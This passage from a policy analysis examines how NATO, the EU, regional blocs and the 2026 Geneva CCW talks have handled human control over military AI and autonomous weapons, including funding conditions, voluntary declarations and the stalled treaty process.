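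The searching drone described earlier could satisfy all six principles. Its makers would have to test it against tanks and give it some way to stop, though a timer might be enough. The principles do not require a person to approve each attack or to be able to call the drone back.

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each ally, to turn the principles into working tools. Its main task was to develop a certification standard. NATO describes this as a process standard, so an assessor would mostly check how a team had worked, such as whether it had defined the system's intended use and kept records. A weapon could therefore pass even if it misidentified too many vehicles.

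NATO's own headquarters and agencies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, but the allies don't have to. The board was also told not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline for the standard. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a page last updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of this work as a milestone, but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard and kept it internal, but it was meant to help companies show that their products were responsible, and they would struggle to do that without access to it.

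### How a shared network creates requirements

NATO's defence planning and technical standards are stronger tools than its principles. Its planners work out what forces the alliance needs, divide them among the allies as targets, and review what each country has delivered. A country can't veto its own targets if all the others agree on them. Separate agreements set standards, for example for data formats. An army can ignore the standards, but then its drones may not be able to receive another ally's radar picture. Companies also have a reason to follow them, because they would rather build one product for 32 buyers than adapt it for each.

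Interoperability could turn a principle like traceability, which commits nobody to very much on its own, into a requirement. If the common format for a target message had fields for the date of the latest image and the officer who approved the strike, every supplier's software would have to fill in both, and an exercise would quickly expose any that didn't.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for "growing interoperability between all AI systems" and a shared testing network based on centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for start-ups. It also calls for "measurable steps" on AI adoption through defence planning, but for responsible use it calls only for a growing range of standards, templates and good practices. NATO's planners would therefore have much less basis for telling a country that it controls its AI badly than for telling it that it has acquired too little.

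Money has since added to the pressure for speed. In March, Bloomberg Government's *NATO to Shift Focus From Tanks to Drones, AI at July Summit* (2026) reported that officials planned to use the July summit in Ankara to steer members' spending towards drones and AI. There, the allies announced Drone Edge, which is to invest more than $40 billion in defences against drones over five years. A 2025 action plan already aims to bring new products into service within 24 months and helps allies to "accept risk". In October, Secretary General Mark Rutte urged the allies' armaments directors to turn commitments into contracts, according to NATO (2026).

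Drone Edge could also provide a safeguard. It includes a marketplace for counter-drone systems that NATO has tested and found compatible, so companies presumably can't sell products there that fail the tests. A NATO range in Latvia ran its first test campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. The effect on human control depends on what the testers measure. For control, how often an interceptor goes after a light aircraft or an ally's drone matters more than how often it hits an enemy drone. NATO doesn't describe the tests on its page.

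### Whose rule applies?

Allies can use the same network while following different rules on the use of force. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines three allies using one kill chain. The first requires a person to authorise each attack, the second allows autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and the third treats the same shot as routine self-defence. If a strike goes wrong, investigators could blame the state that owned the weapon, the state whose sensor found the target, or the commander who configured the network. NATO has not decided in advance which of them is responsible.

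NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is to connect thousands of drones, sensors and satellites from northern Finland to the Black Sea, according to *Politico*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of a Politico report. A data system under development links otherwise incompatible command software from several allies. Major Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who manages the system, said that people would decide what the drones strike but would not have to fly them, because no army has a million pilots.

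That keeps a human in the loop, but each person could have a heavy workload. If 1,000 drones each proposed one target an hour and 50 officers were on duty, each officer would have three minutes per target. If the drones belonged to five countries, the officer would also need to know which country's rules applied to each drone.

Oktenli proposes that every ally declare its threshold in a machine-readable form. The network would apply the strictest threshold by default and record which one it had used, and allies would practise handling disagreements in exercises. The record and the exercises seem worth having in any case. The default is harder to accept for air defence, because one cautious ally could slow everyone's response to a missile, though allies could agree on an exception for incoming objects. Some national standards, such as "context-appropriate human involvement", also can't be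 written as a setting in the way that "a person must authorise each attack" can.

In practice, the gap between national rules may be narrower than Oktenli suggests. He contrasts American policy with Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that work entirely without human control. If Germany, like France, accepts limits set before launch as human control, Germany and the United States could use many of the same weapons.

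### The 2026 debate about relaxing control

In late May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* described a growing debate inside NATO over whether to loosen ethical constraints to compete with adversaries' autonomous weapons. There is little public evidence of a debate across the alliance. The article is mainly about the British minister Al Carns, who insisted that he was not departing from his government's policy. Semafor also reported a wider debate but did not name the other countries involved.

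NATO's top commander in Europe, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, has asked for more flexibility in defending against drones and presented proposals to the allies' ambassadors. DroneXL (2026) quotes a NATO official who told Politico that the alliance "needs nations to do their part" by dropping their restrictions. These seem to be national limits on how commanders may use an ally's forces. Removing them could speed up the decision to shoot while still leaving it to a person.

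Carns was speaking in Riga. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones meant for a Russian oil facility had hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is right, the drones' software replaced the target people had chosen in Russia with a similar-looking one in a NATO country.

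The allies have not changed the six principles. These never required approval of each attack, so a government could relax its national rule and still comply with them.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates civilian AI in detail but does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies promote interoperability, attributes this exclusion to the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and to the legislators' view that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

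The EU AI Act covers AI with both military and civilian uses. A recognition program used only by artillery units is exempt, but if border police start using it, the Act applies to their use. The police might have to meet stricter rules on documentation and oversight than soldiers using the same program to find targets.

A general EU law on military AI would therefore be difficult to pass, even if most governments wanted one. The EU has more freedom in deciding what to fund.

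### The condition on the European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund's budget for joint research and development from 2021 to 2027 is now €9.45 billion, after a €1.5 billion increase in 2024. Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) excludes from the fund's support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets in strikes against humans. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, calls this the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

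The clause is narrow. It requires only the possibility of control, so a drone that offers all three settings seems to qualify, even if its operators would nearly always let it choose for itself. It covers only strikes against humans, which clearly excludes a weapon that attacks empty radar vehicles, but it is debatable whether it covers one that attacks a crewed tank. The Fund can still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The regulation does not define meaningful human control.

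Enforcement starts when a group of companies applying for funding submits an ethics self-assessment, which the Commission screens with independent experts before signing a contract. If the proposal raises serious issues, they can examine it more closely, and the Commission must reject it if it is ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise and points out that the EU excluded no company from the 2021 round. The lack of exclusions is weak evidence about this clause, because ENAAT was referring to exclusions under general financial rules. A clause that worked well might also discourage bad proposals, leaving the Commission with nothing to reject. The Commission could show whether the screening works by publishing how many projects the experts questioned and what the companies then changed.

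The condition also applies only to the funded project. The Fund does not pay for production, the EU does not own the resulting weapons, and the regulation has no procedure for checking how an army later changes the software. A state could therefore take a drone that met the condition and remove the setting in which a person picks the target.

A company that dislikes the condition can look for money elsewhere. The Fund can cover all the costs of research, but normally only 20 per cent of the costs of a prototype, or up to 55 per cent with every bonus. From the prototype stage on, at least two participating countries must show that they intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way, and they must agree on common specifications. If those countries wrote a form of human control into the specifications, they could achieve more than the Fund's condition does, because the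 requirement might carry over into their orders.

A change in December 2025 lets Ukraine take part in the Fund on the same terms as non-EU members of the European Economic Area. A Ukrainian company that wants this money for a new attack drone must now meet a condition on human control that Ukraine has not put into a published policy of its own.

### What Parliament achieved, and where it had no vote

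The European Parliament had demanded a rule of this kind for years. In September 2018 it called for negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said it wanted to keep them out of EU defence funding. Its resolutions are not binding, though Turek considers them influential. But Parliament and the member states had to pass the law for the Fund together, and that law, the 2021 regulation, contains the exclusion. Although other institutions may also have wanted it, few political demands in this field can be traced so clearly into binding law.

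SAFE, the EU's largest new source of defence money, has no such clause. Created in May 2025, it offers member states up to €150 billion in loans, about 16 times the Fund's budget, to buy weapons together. Drones and AI are eligible. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) leaves existing international bans in place but sets no condition on human control. The member states' governments adopted it alone, under emergency powers that gave Parliament no vote. Parliament's exclusion may explain the missing clause, because EDIRPA, a 2023 EU law on joint arms purchases that Parliament helped to pass, excludes the same kind of autonomous weapons as the Fund.

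| | European Defence Fund | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Money | €9.45 billion, mostly grants | Up to €150 billion in loans |
| Purpose | Research and development | Purchases |
| Who passed the law | Parliament and governments | Governments alone |
| Condition on autonomous weapons | Yes, for strikes against humans | None |
| Main conditions | Companies from several countries, and later several buyers | At most 35 per cent of component costs from outside Europe |
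| Timetable | Until the end of 2027 | Payments until the end of 2030 |

SAFE's conditions favour speed and European suppliers. States can treat their purchases as urgent and negotiate with a company without first advertising the contract. For AI and larger drones, the contractor must be free to change the design without permission from a government or company outside the scheme. This could indirectly help human control, because a buyer that wants an extra confirmation step could get one without US approval. The rule doesn't cover small drones, which include most of the cheap attack drones at the Ukrainian front.

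It would matter because European forces depend heavily on American technology. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) notes that even flagship European programmes rely on American cloud services and on algorithms that combine sensor data, and questions how far European states can enforce their own standards of control in such systems.

Further changes put readiness first. In late 2025 the Council of the European Union (2025) said that removing regulatory burdens was necessary for defence readiness. Mondaq reports that a wider package of EU measures lets the Defence Fund award money directly and pay for tests outside the EU, and amends the definition of "controversial weapons" in rules on sustainable investment. The tests could improve safety if companies used them to learn how their software fails in real conditions. If the definition covers only weapons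 that treaties prohibit, a fund that avoids controversial weapons could still invest in autonomous ones.

### The African Union and the Freetown communiqué

The African Union has treated AI mainly as a development issue. Its continental strategy, which governments endorsed in July 2024, focuses on skills, data, infrastructure and public services. The union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, considered the dangers separately and, after meetings in 2024 and 2025, asked officials to prepare a common African position on AI, peace and security. The union does not appear to have adopted a standard for control over weapons.

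West African states went further in April 2024, when members of the regional bloc ECOWAS, meeting in Freetown, Sierra Leone, called on states to urgently negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and to keep human control over the use of force. Sierra Leone had already helped to propose a treaty in Geneva in 2022, so it was spreading its own policy to its neighbours, much as Singapore did in ASEAN.

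Most West African governments have supported United Nations resolutions on the subject since Freetown, but most had also done so before. Mali voted against the first such resolution in December 2023, and Niger abstained. Both left ECOWAS in January 2025, along with Burkina Faso. All three have bought Turkish armed drones and use them against insurgents, so the communiqué no longer represents some of the region's most active drone users.

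None of the remaining members appears to have turned the communiqué into a national law or a published rule for its army. The African Union could have more influence through its peace operations, such as the one in Somalia. It authorises these missions and could require the contributing armies to follow a common rule on drones and targeting software. Foreign donors pay for much of the missions' work, so they could require this too.

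### Belén and the Caribbean

Latin American and Caribbean states had agreed on a position more than a year before Freetown. In February 2023, more than 30 of them met in Belén, Costa Rica, and promised to work for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, with both prohibitions and regulations. They considered meaningful human control essential. In September 2023, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration with a similar demand in Trinidad and Tobago. The islands are more likely to be threatened by criminal gangs that obtain these weapons than by an invading army.

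These texts gave small states a way to make their views known. Several Caribbean countries have never joined the convention under which the Geneva talks take place, but all have a vote in the General Assembly, where most supported the resolutions. A common text also helps a small foreign ministry with no expert on autonomous weapons, because its diplomats can support a position others have already worked out.

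Not every government has kept to the position it took in these texts. Argentina was among the states that proposed a treaty in Geneva in 2022, and it backed the Belén communiqué. Under President Javier Milei, it abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in late 2025, and the communiqué imposed no penalty for doing so.

Domestic effects are hard to find. Costa Rica has had no army since the 1940s, so its leadership could not change military procurement at home. Brazil, which has a large arms industry, would be a better test, but it does not appear to have enacted a law on autonomous weapons.

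### Which influence can be traced?

Spain lists 45 governments as having endorsed the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), the outcome of the 2026 REAIM summit. The list roughly indicates whether regional positions carry over into voluntary commitments on military AI.

| Organisation | Members | Endorsed the A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 22 |
| NATO | 32 | 24 |
| African Union | 55 | 4 |
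| ECOWAS | 12 | 2 |
| CARICOM | 15 | 0 |

Membership of a bloc evidently did not determine whether a country endorsed the voluntary text. Most countries in the regions that called most clearly for a treaty did not endorse it, including Costa Rica and Sierra Leone. They may have thought that voluntary promises would distract from a treaty, or they may not have sent anyone with authority to sign. The EU members that did not endorse the text are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Four of the five border Russia, which may make them more reluctant to accept limits, but Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and endorsed it.

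Bloc positions help to explain how governments speak and vote, although the leading states usually held the same view beforehand. Their effect on weapons is much harder to find. Funding conditions can at least be traced in law, from the European Parliament's demand to a clause that every applicant to the European Defence Fund must satisfy. That clause changes what companies can develop with the money, but it doesn't oblige any government to change its own policy.

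Common standards probably have the greatest effect on equipment, because an ally that ignores them can't connect to the others. So far NATO has used them for data and compatibility, and has left human control to national rules. Training could be effective too, since Drone Edge is meant to give allied forces five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. Most of them will be new, but NATO has not published what they will learn.

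The Defence Fund expires at the end of 2027. If Parliament and the governments want to keep its condition on autonomous weapons, they will have to write it into whatever replaces the Fund. They could also attach it to any loan scheme that follows SAFE, since SAFE offers far more money than the Fund.

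## What have the global talks settled, and why is there no treaty?

Governments bring their national and regional positions to two sets of global talks. One produces voluntary commitments on all military AI, including software that recommends targets. The other, in Geneva, could produce law, but it covers only autonomous weapons, and any participating state can block an agreement. Governments have agreed on more in both than news coverage suggests, but never on a rule that would require a state to give up a weapon it wants.

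### Four voluntary texts

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its short Call to Action. At the same summit, American officials presented their own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final version that November.

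Governments that endorse the Political Declaration agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, to carry out legal reviews, and to test systems throughout their working lives. They also agree to train people to resist automation bias and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this follows the Pentagon's own rules, so Washington had to change little, and allies without a policy had a ready-made one to adopt.

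| Text | Governments behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

Only some of the texts include a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The American draft of February 2023 committed governments to keeping people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The final Declaration left this out, the Seoul Blueprint included it, and the A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons.

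America's absence in 2026 probably has more to do with the Trump administration's dislike of multilateral commitments on AI than with the demands of the A Coruña text. Under that text, the degree of human involvement only has to be "appropriate" to the context, the task and the system, which is very close to the American standard. Washington could have endorsed nearly all of it without changing a rule. More demanding texts might still explain China's absence since The Hague.

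### What the A Coruña text would mean for one navy

Most of the national measures in REAIM's *Pathways to Action* are ordinary good management. Suppose a navy buys a program that watches radar and camera feeds and flags boats that behave like attackers. To follow the text, it would do the following:

- **Risk assessment.** Before using the program, officials work out what happens if it mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker. They revise the assessment when the ship moves from the open sea to a crowded strait.
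- **Testing.** Testers approve the program for defined uses. If they have tried it only by day and in calm water, the crew shouldn't rely on it at night in a storm.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers examine AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare, as far as the state's existing obligations require.
- **Audit trail.** The navy keeps records throughout the program's life and reports incidents. Useful records would include the software version, the image, the warning and what the officer did about it.
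- **National focal point.** One official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, coordinates the work across departments and deals with foreign counterparts.

The wording is weak, and governments need only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the appointment of a focal point. The legal review might not cover this program, because software that flags boats may not count as a weapon. Britain was already doing most of what the text calls for. Endorsers have no deadline and don't have to report what they have done, so nobody can tell from the list whether any of the 45 has changed anything.

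Under the text, governments are also to share their policies and methods of legal review with each other, explore visits to each other's facilities, and consider crisis lines. These measures matter most between enemies, but few pairs of enemies both endorsed the text. Ukraine endorsed it without Russia, Pakistan without India, Armenia without Azerbaijan, and South Korea without North Korea. Greece and Türkiye are perhaps the only obvious rivals that both endorsed it.

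Europe dominates the list that Spain published for REAIM.

| Region | Endorsers | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, with Türkiye, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia | 31 | Most EU members, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and others |
| Asia | 5 | Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Africa | 4 | Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal |
| Latin America | 3 | Chile, Ecuador, Panama |
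| North America | 1 | Canada |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |

More than two-thirds of the endorsers are European. Israel, Iran and the Gulf states are not among them, although several of these countries buy, build or use military AI on a large scale. The UN General Assembly has a much wider membership and has passed two resolutions on AI in the military domain, 79/239 and 80/58, but these are not binding either.

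### What the experts in Geneva agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their review conference in 2021 they could not agree on any step towards new law, and UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, criticised the convention for letting a few states block the majority.

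In 2023 the parties gave their expert group the narrower job of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". This let both sides work on the same text, since supporters of a treaty could think of it as a draft treaty and opponents could think of it as a set of guidelines. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. A week later, delegates reviewed the result at a preparatory meeting that the United Nations has transcribed, and many listed what they had lost.

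| Subject | Agreed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | A working description based on what a system can do | A final definition |
| Existing law | The law of armed conflict applies, with related prohibitions | An express ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit |
| Human role | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly | Human authorisation of major changes to the mission or targets |
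| Development | Measures to reduce risk and bias throughout a system's life | Predictability, reliability and traceability; legal review after modifications |
| Responsibility | People and states answer for the weapon's use | Detailed procedures for holding them to account |
| Targets | No new limit | A ban on targeting people; a limit to objects that are military by nature |

Delegates disagreed about whether the report contains the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Spain regard the report as confirming that approach, while Cuba complained that the approach was missing. Both views are defensible, because the report has a section of prohibitions but these add little or nothing to existing law. Türkiye stated for the record that the word "must" in the report refers only to obligations each state already has.

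According to an analysis on the Lieber Institute's site, the report does little more than restate the law of armed conflict. Brazil's delegate thought the report fell short even of that, because the group could not agree to repeat the law's existing ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects.

For years, states could excuse delay by saying that nobody knew what an autonomous weapon was. Through the group, the United States, Russia, China and India have now all accepted a description. They have also accepted that lawful use requires human control and judgement. The American delegate counted both among the group's main advances.

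A treaty built on these elements would not cover software that only recommends targets. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general. Only voluntary texts currently cover military AI in general.

### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists cite different totals for the number of states that support a treaty, and the largest overstates that support. On 29 October 2026, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

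States that vote for negotiations do not commit themselves to signing the resulting treaty. Костенко, citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favour a new treaty. Fewer had said they were ready to start negotiating at once on the basis of the Geneva text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put their number at 66 in a count published in August, and by September it had risen to 76, according to Human Rights Watch. Of those 76 states, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of the convention's 128 members.

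The Assembly's support has not grown in three years, but the wording of its resolutions has changed. The first resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in committee in 2023, and the one in 2025 won 156. Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted that the 2025 resolution urged states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", while the 2026 one urged them to negotiate. About as many governments as before voted for the stronger text. This is some progress, but the same few powers still opposed it.

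### The case for a binding two-tier treaty

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants but does not specify how large an area an autonomous weapon may search, or for how long, so each government can decide for itself. Austria's delegate argued at the preparatory meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. One army might consider a ten-hour search over a whole district lawful while its ally considered it indiscriminate, and neither could point to an agreed text.

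The two tiers would cover different weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the July draft. One would ban weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The other would let all other weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

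It justifies the second rule on the grounds that a lawful target can stop being one after a weapon is launched. An army may borrow a civilian bus to move soldiers, which makes the bus a lawful target. A weapon launched at that point could hit the bus after the soldiers have left and it has returned to its ordinary route. A tank has no civilian use to return to, so an old judgement about it is much less likely to be wrong.

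The ICRC's concerns about autonomous weapons that target people also extend beyond the battlefield. If armies have these weapons, police forces may want them too. Human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and a sensor that reacts to a human body cannot determine whether other options remain. Armed groups might also acquire or modify the weapons. A treaty could stop the states that join it from making and exporting them, though it would not bind criminal gangs.

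Supporters accept that the September text has gaps, but they want to fill them during negotiations rather than beforehand. Norway pointed out that when CCW parties negotiated rules on unexploded munitions in the early 2000s, technical experts met alongside the negotiators. The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the group's old mandate was over, using words such as "consummated" and "discharged". Panama suggested that five days a year would be enough if governments only wanted to keep talking.

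The main weakness of this case is that supporters could not keep everything they wanted. By July the group had removed the limit to military objects, and the July draft had no ban on targeting people. The limit could also be a problem for some states sympathetic to a treaty. Ukraine is among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, and its Hornet drones reportedly hunt supply vehicles, many of which may be ordinary lorries that are military only because of how they are used.

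### The case against a binding commitment

The American objection is mainly about clarity. According to Reaching Critical Will, American diplomats said that states already interpret phrases such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control" differently, and that merging judgement and control into one standard would leave even more room for interpretation. They would rather spell out what the existing rules mean for autonomous weapons and which measures help soldiers obey those rules.

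In September the American delegate said that technology and practice are changing fast. The delegate wanted the talks to run for several years, with more meeting days, technical subgroups and a voluntary exchange of national practices. In October the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

This argument has considerable merit. Britain uses the words "meaningful human control" and would still permit much the same weapons as France or Japan, so putting the phrase in a treaty might change very little. But the July draft did contain precise measures, and the United States was among the states that pressed to remove predictability and traceability. It is hard to write a binding text that satisfies a government that finds general standards too vague and specific ones too restrictive.

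Russia objects to a treaty on principle, because it sees no gap in the law and no convincing reason for preventive bans. It wants the expert group to remain a place for discussion. Its diplomats argue that machines can follow the law better than people. If so, a preventive ban could outlaw a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives. But that argument does not apply to a ban limited to weapons whose effects users cannot control.

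Israel's delegate gave no detailed reasons in September, saying only that the CCW was the right forum and that the agreed elements left their own legal status open. In earlier rounds, Israeli diplomats argued that existing law is adequate and that autonomy may allow more precise attacks. Israel also has practical interests at stake, since it has exported the radar-hunting Harpy for decades and its air defences may have only seconds to respond to a rocket. Supporters of a treaty could exempt defence against incoming objects, but they could hardly accommodate the Harpy exports.

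Several governments that did not vote against the resolution in October also have reservations. Türkiye does not want the group's work to be a step towards a binding instrument, or anyone to read the report as requiring companies to share source code or training data. India wants the group to keep deliberating and to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home. According to Excélsior, China says it favours a binding instrument "when the conditions have matured". A researcher at the French institute IFRI calls this calculated ambiguity, which lets Beijing avoid voting with Washington without accepting any limit.

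### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the parties to move towards a binding instrument, which he had wanted by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed launching negotiations. Four of the seven had also endorsed the A Coruña text, so some governments evidently support both voluntary promises and a treaty.

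The conference ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

| | Time | Task | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
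| Campaigners' demand | One year | Negotiate a protocol | Yes |
| American proposal of October | Five years | Develop an instrument | No |
| Outcome of November | Two years, to 2028 | "Elaborate" an instrument | Undecided |

Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots set out the campaigners' demand. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

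The verb has received more attention than it deserves, because the General Assembly has told committees to "elaborate" conventions that became binding treaties, including the UN Convention against Corruption. The blank in the last column is a more serious problem. A News reports that the expert group can recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. But both the group and the parties work by consensus, so one government can block the text, then the recommendation, and then the protocol.

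### The veto and the ways round it

Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes if no party formally objects, so one government can block what 127 others support. The rule exists because military powers would be unlikely to discuss their weapons in a forum where states without such weapons could outvote them. Japan and South Korea value the CCW because the major powers take part in it.

Opponents still have to make some concessions, because if they blocked every mandate, the majority would have a strong reason to leave and write a treaty elsewhere. That may be why the United States and Russia accepted the November text. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) made a similar point about the previous mandate, which the campaign thought was long partly to keep the subject away from the General Assembly.

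States have several ways to make a treaty on weapons, and they have tried most of them.

| Route | What it takes | Precedent | Did the main powers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | No party objects | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes: the United States, Russia and China |
| General Assembly | A majority vote | Arms trade, 2013; nuclear ban, 2017 | China joined the first in 2020; no nuclear-armed state joined the second |
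| Separate conference | A group of willing states | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | None of the three |

The arms trade treaty is the most encouraging precedent for the majority. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, but within days its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. If the Geneva group nearly completes a text by 2028, supporters could take that to the General Assembly too.

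Panama mentioned another option, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that want negotiations would be enough. The conference would probably still need consensus to adopt a protocol, because the article requires it to do so in the same way as the original convention was adopted.

The majority has so far chosen to keep the talks within the convention. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate as much as any other state, but its delegate warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. Russia's objection has prevented a protocol, and more than 100 states have held back from writing a treaty without Russia because they doubt it would be worth much. Singapore's delegate said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that can build and operate these weapons were not parties.

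### Would a treaty without the main producers change anything?

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as successes. States agreed both treaties after the CCW had failed to produce a ban. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 had more than 160 parties at its height. They destroyed over 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and most of the roughly 50 countries that had produced such mines stopped doing so. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although clearance and the end of several wars also contributed.

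The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries outside it. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But it had stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so public pressure may have produced both the treaty and the American restraint.

The cluster munitions convention is a clearer case of indirect influence. Its parties destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions and blamed the political climate for poor sales, although the American government had not changed its position.

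War has undone part of this. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention. Recorded casualties rose above 6,000 in 2024.

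On this evidence, a treaty without the main producers would change what most of its parties buy, and might make some companies more cautious. It would do little to restrain Russia, and some parties might withdraw when they felt threatened. Such a treaty would have some value, particularly for countries that have not yet bought autonomous weapons, but much less than its supporters hope.

Autonomous weapons would also be harder to regulate by treaty than mines, because inspectors can't check software as easily as they can count mines in a depot. Stigma works best against weapons that armies can do without. Mines had lost much of their value for rich armies by 1997, while drones with onboard AI are becoming more valuable every year.

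The comparison is closest for weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed ban takes its key wording from the Mine Ban Treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one that explodes at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Parties to that treaty have given up one weapon that kills whoever sets it off, and might extend the principle to drones fairly easily.

Blinding lasers are a precedent for negotiating a ban with the major powers' agreement. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned them by consensus before any army had fielded them widely. The ban covered only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and other military lasers remained legal under it. An equally narrow ban on autonomous weapons might cover only those whose effects nobody can predict or limit, which no competent commander should want. The Geneva group's draft included that prohibition until the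 last week of talks, when the group removed it.

The group may agree sooner on the legal review of modified weapons, a more modest issue that the United States, France and Ireland all named as unresolved in September. For a drone whose software changes every few weeks, a rule on when an update requires a new review would affect more decisions than another definition of control. Governments could adopt such a rule at home without waiting for 2028.
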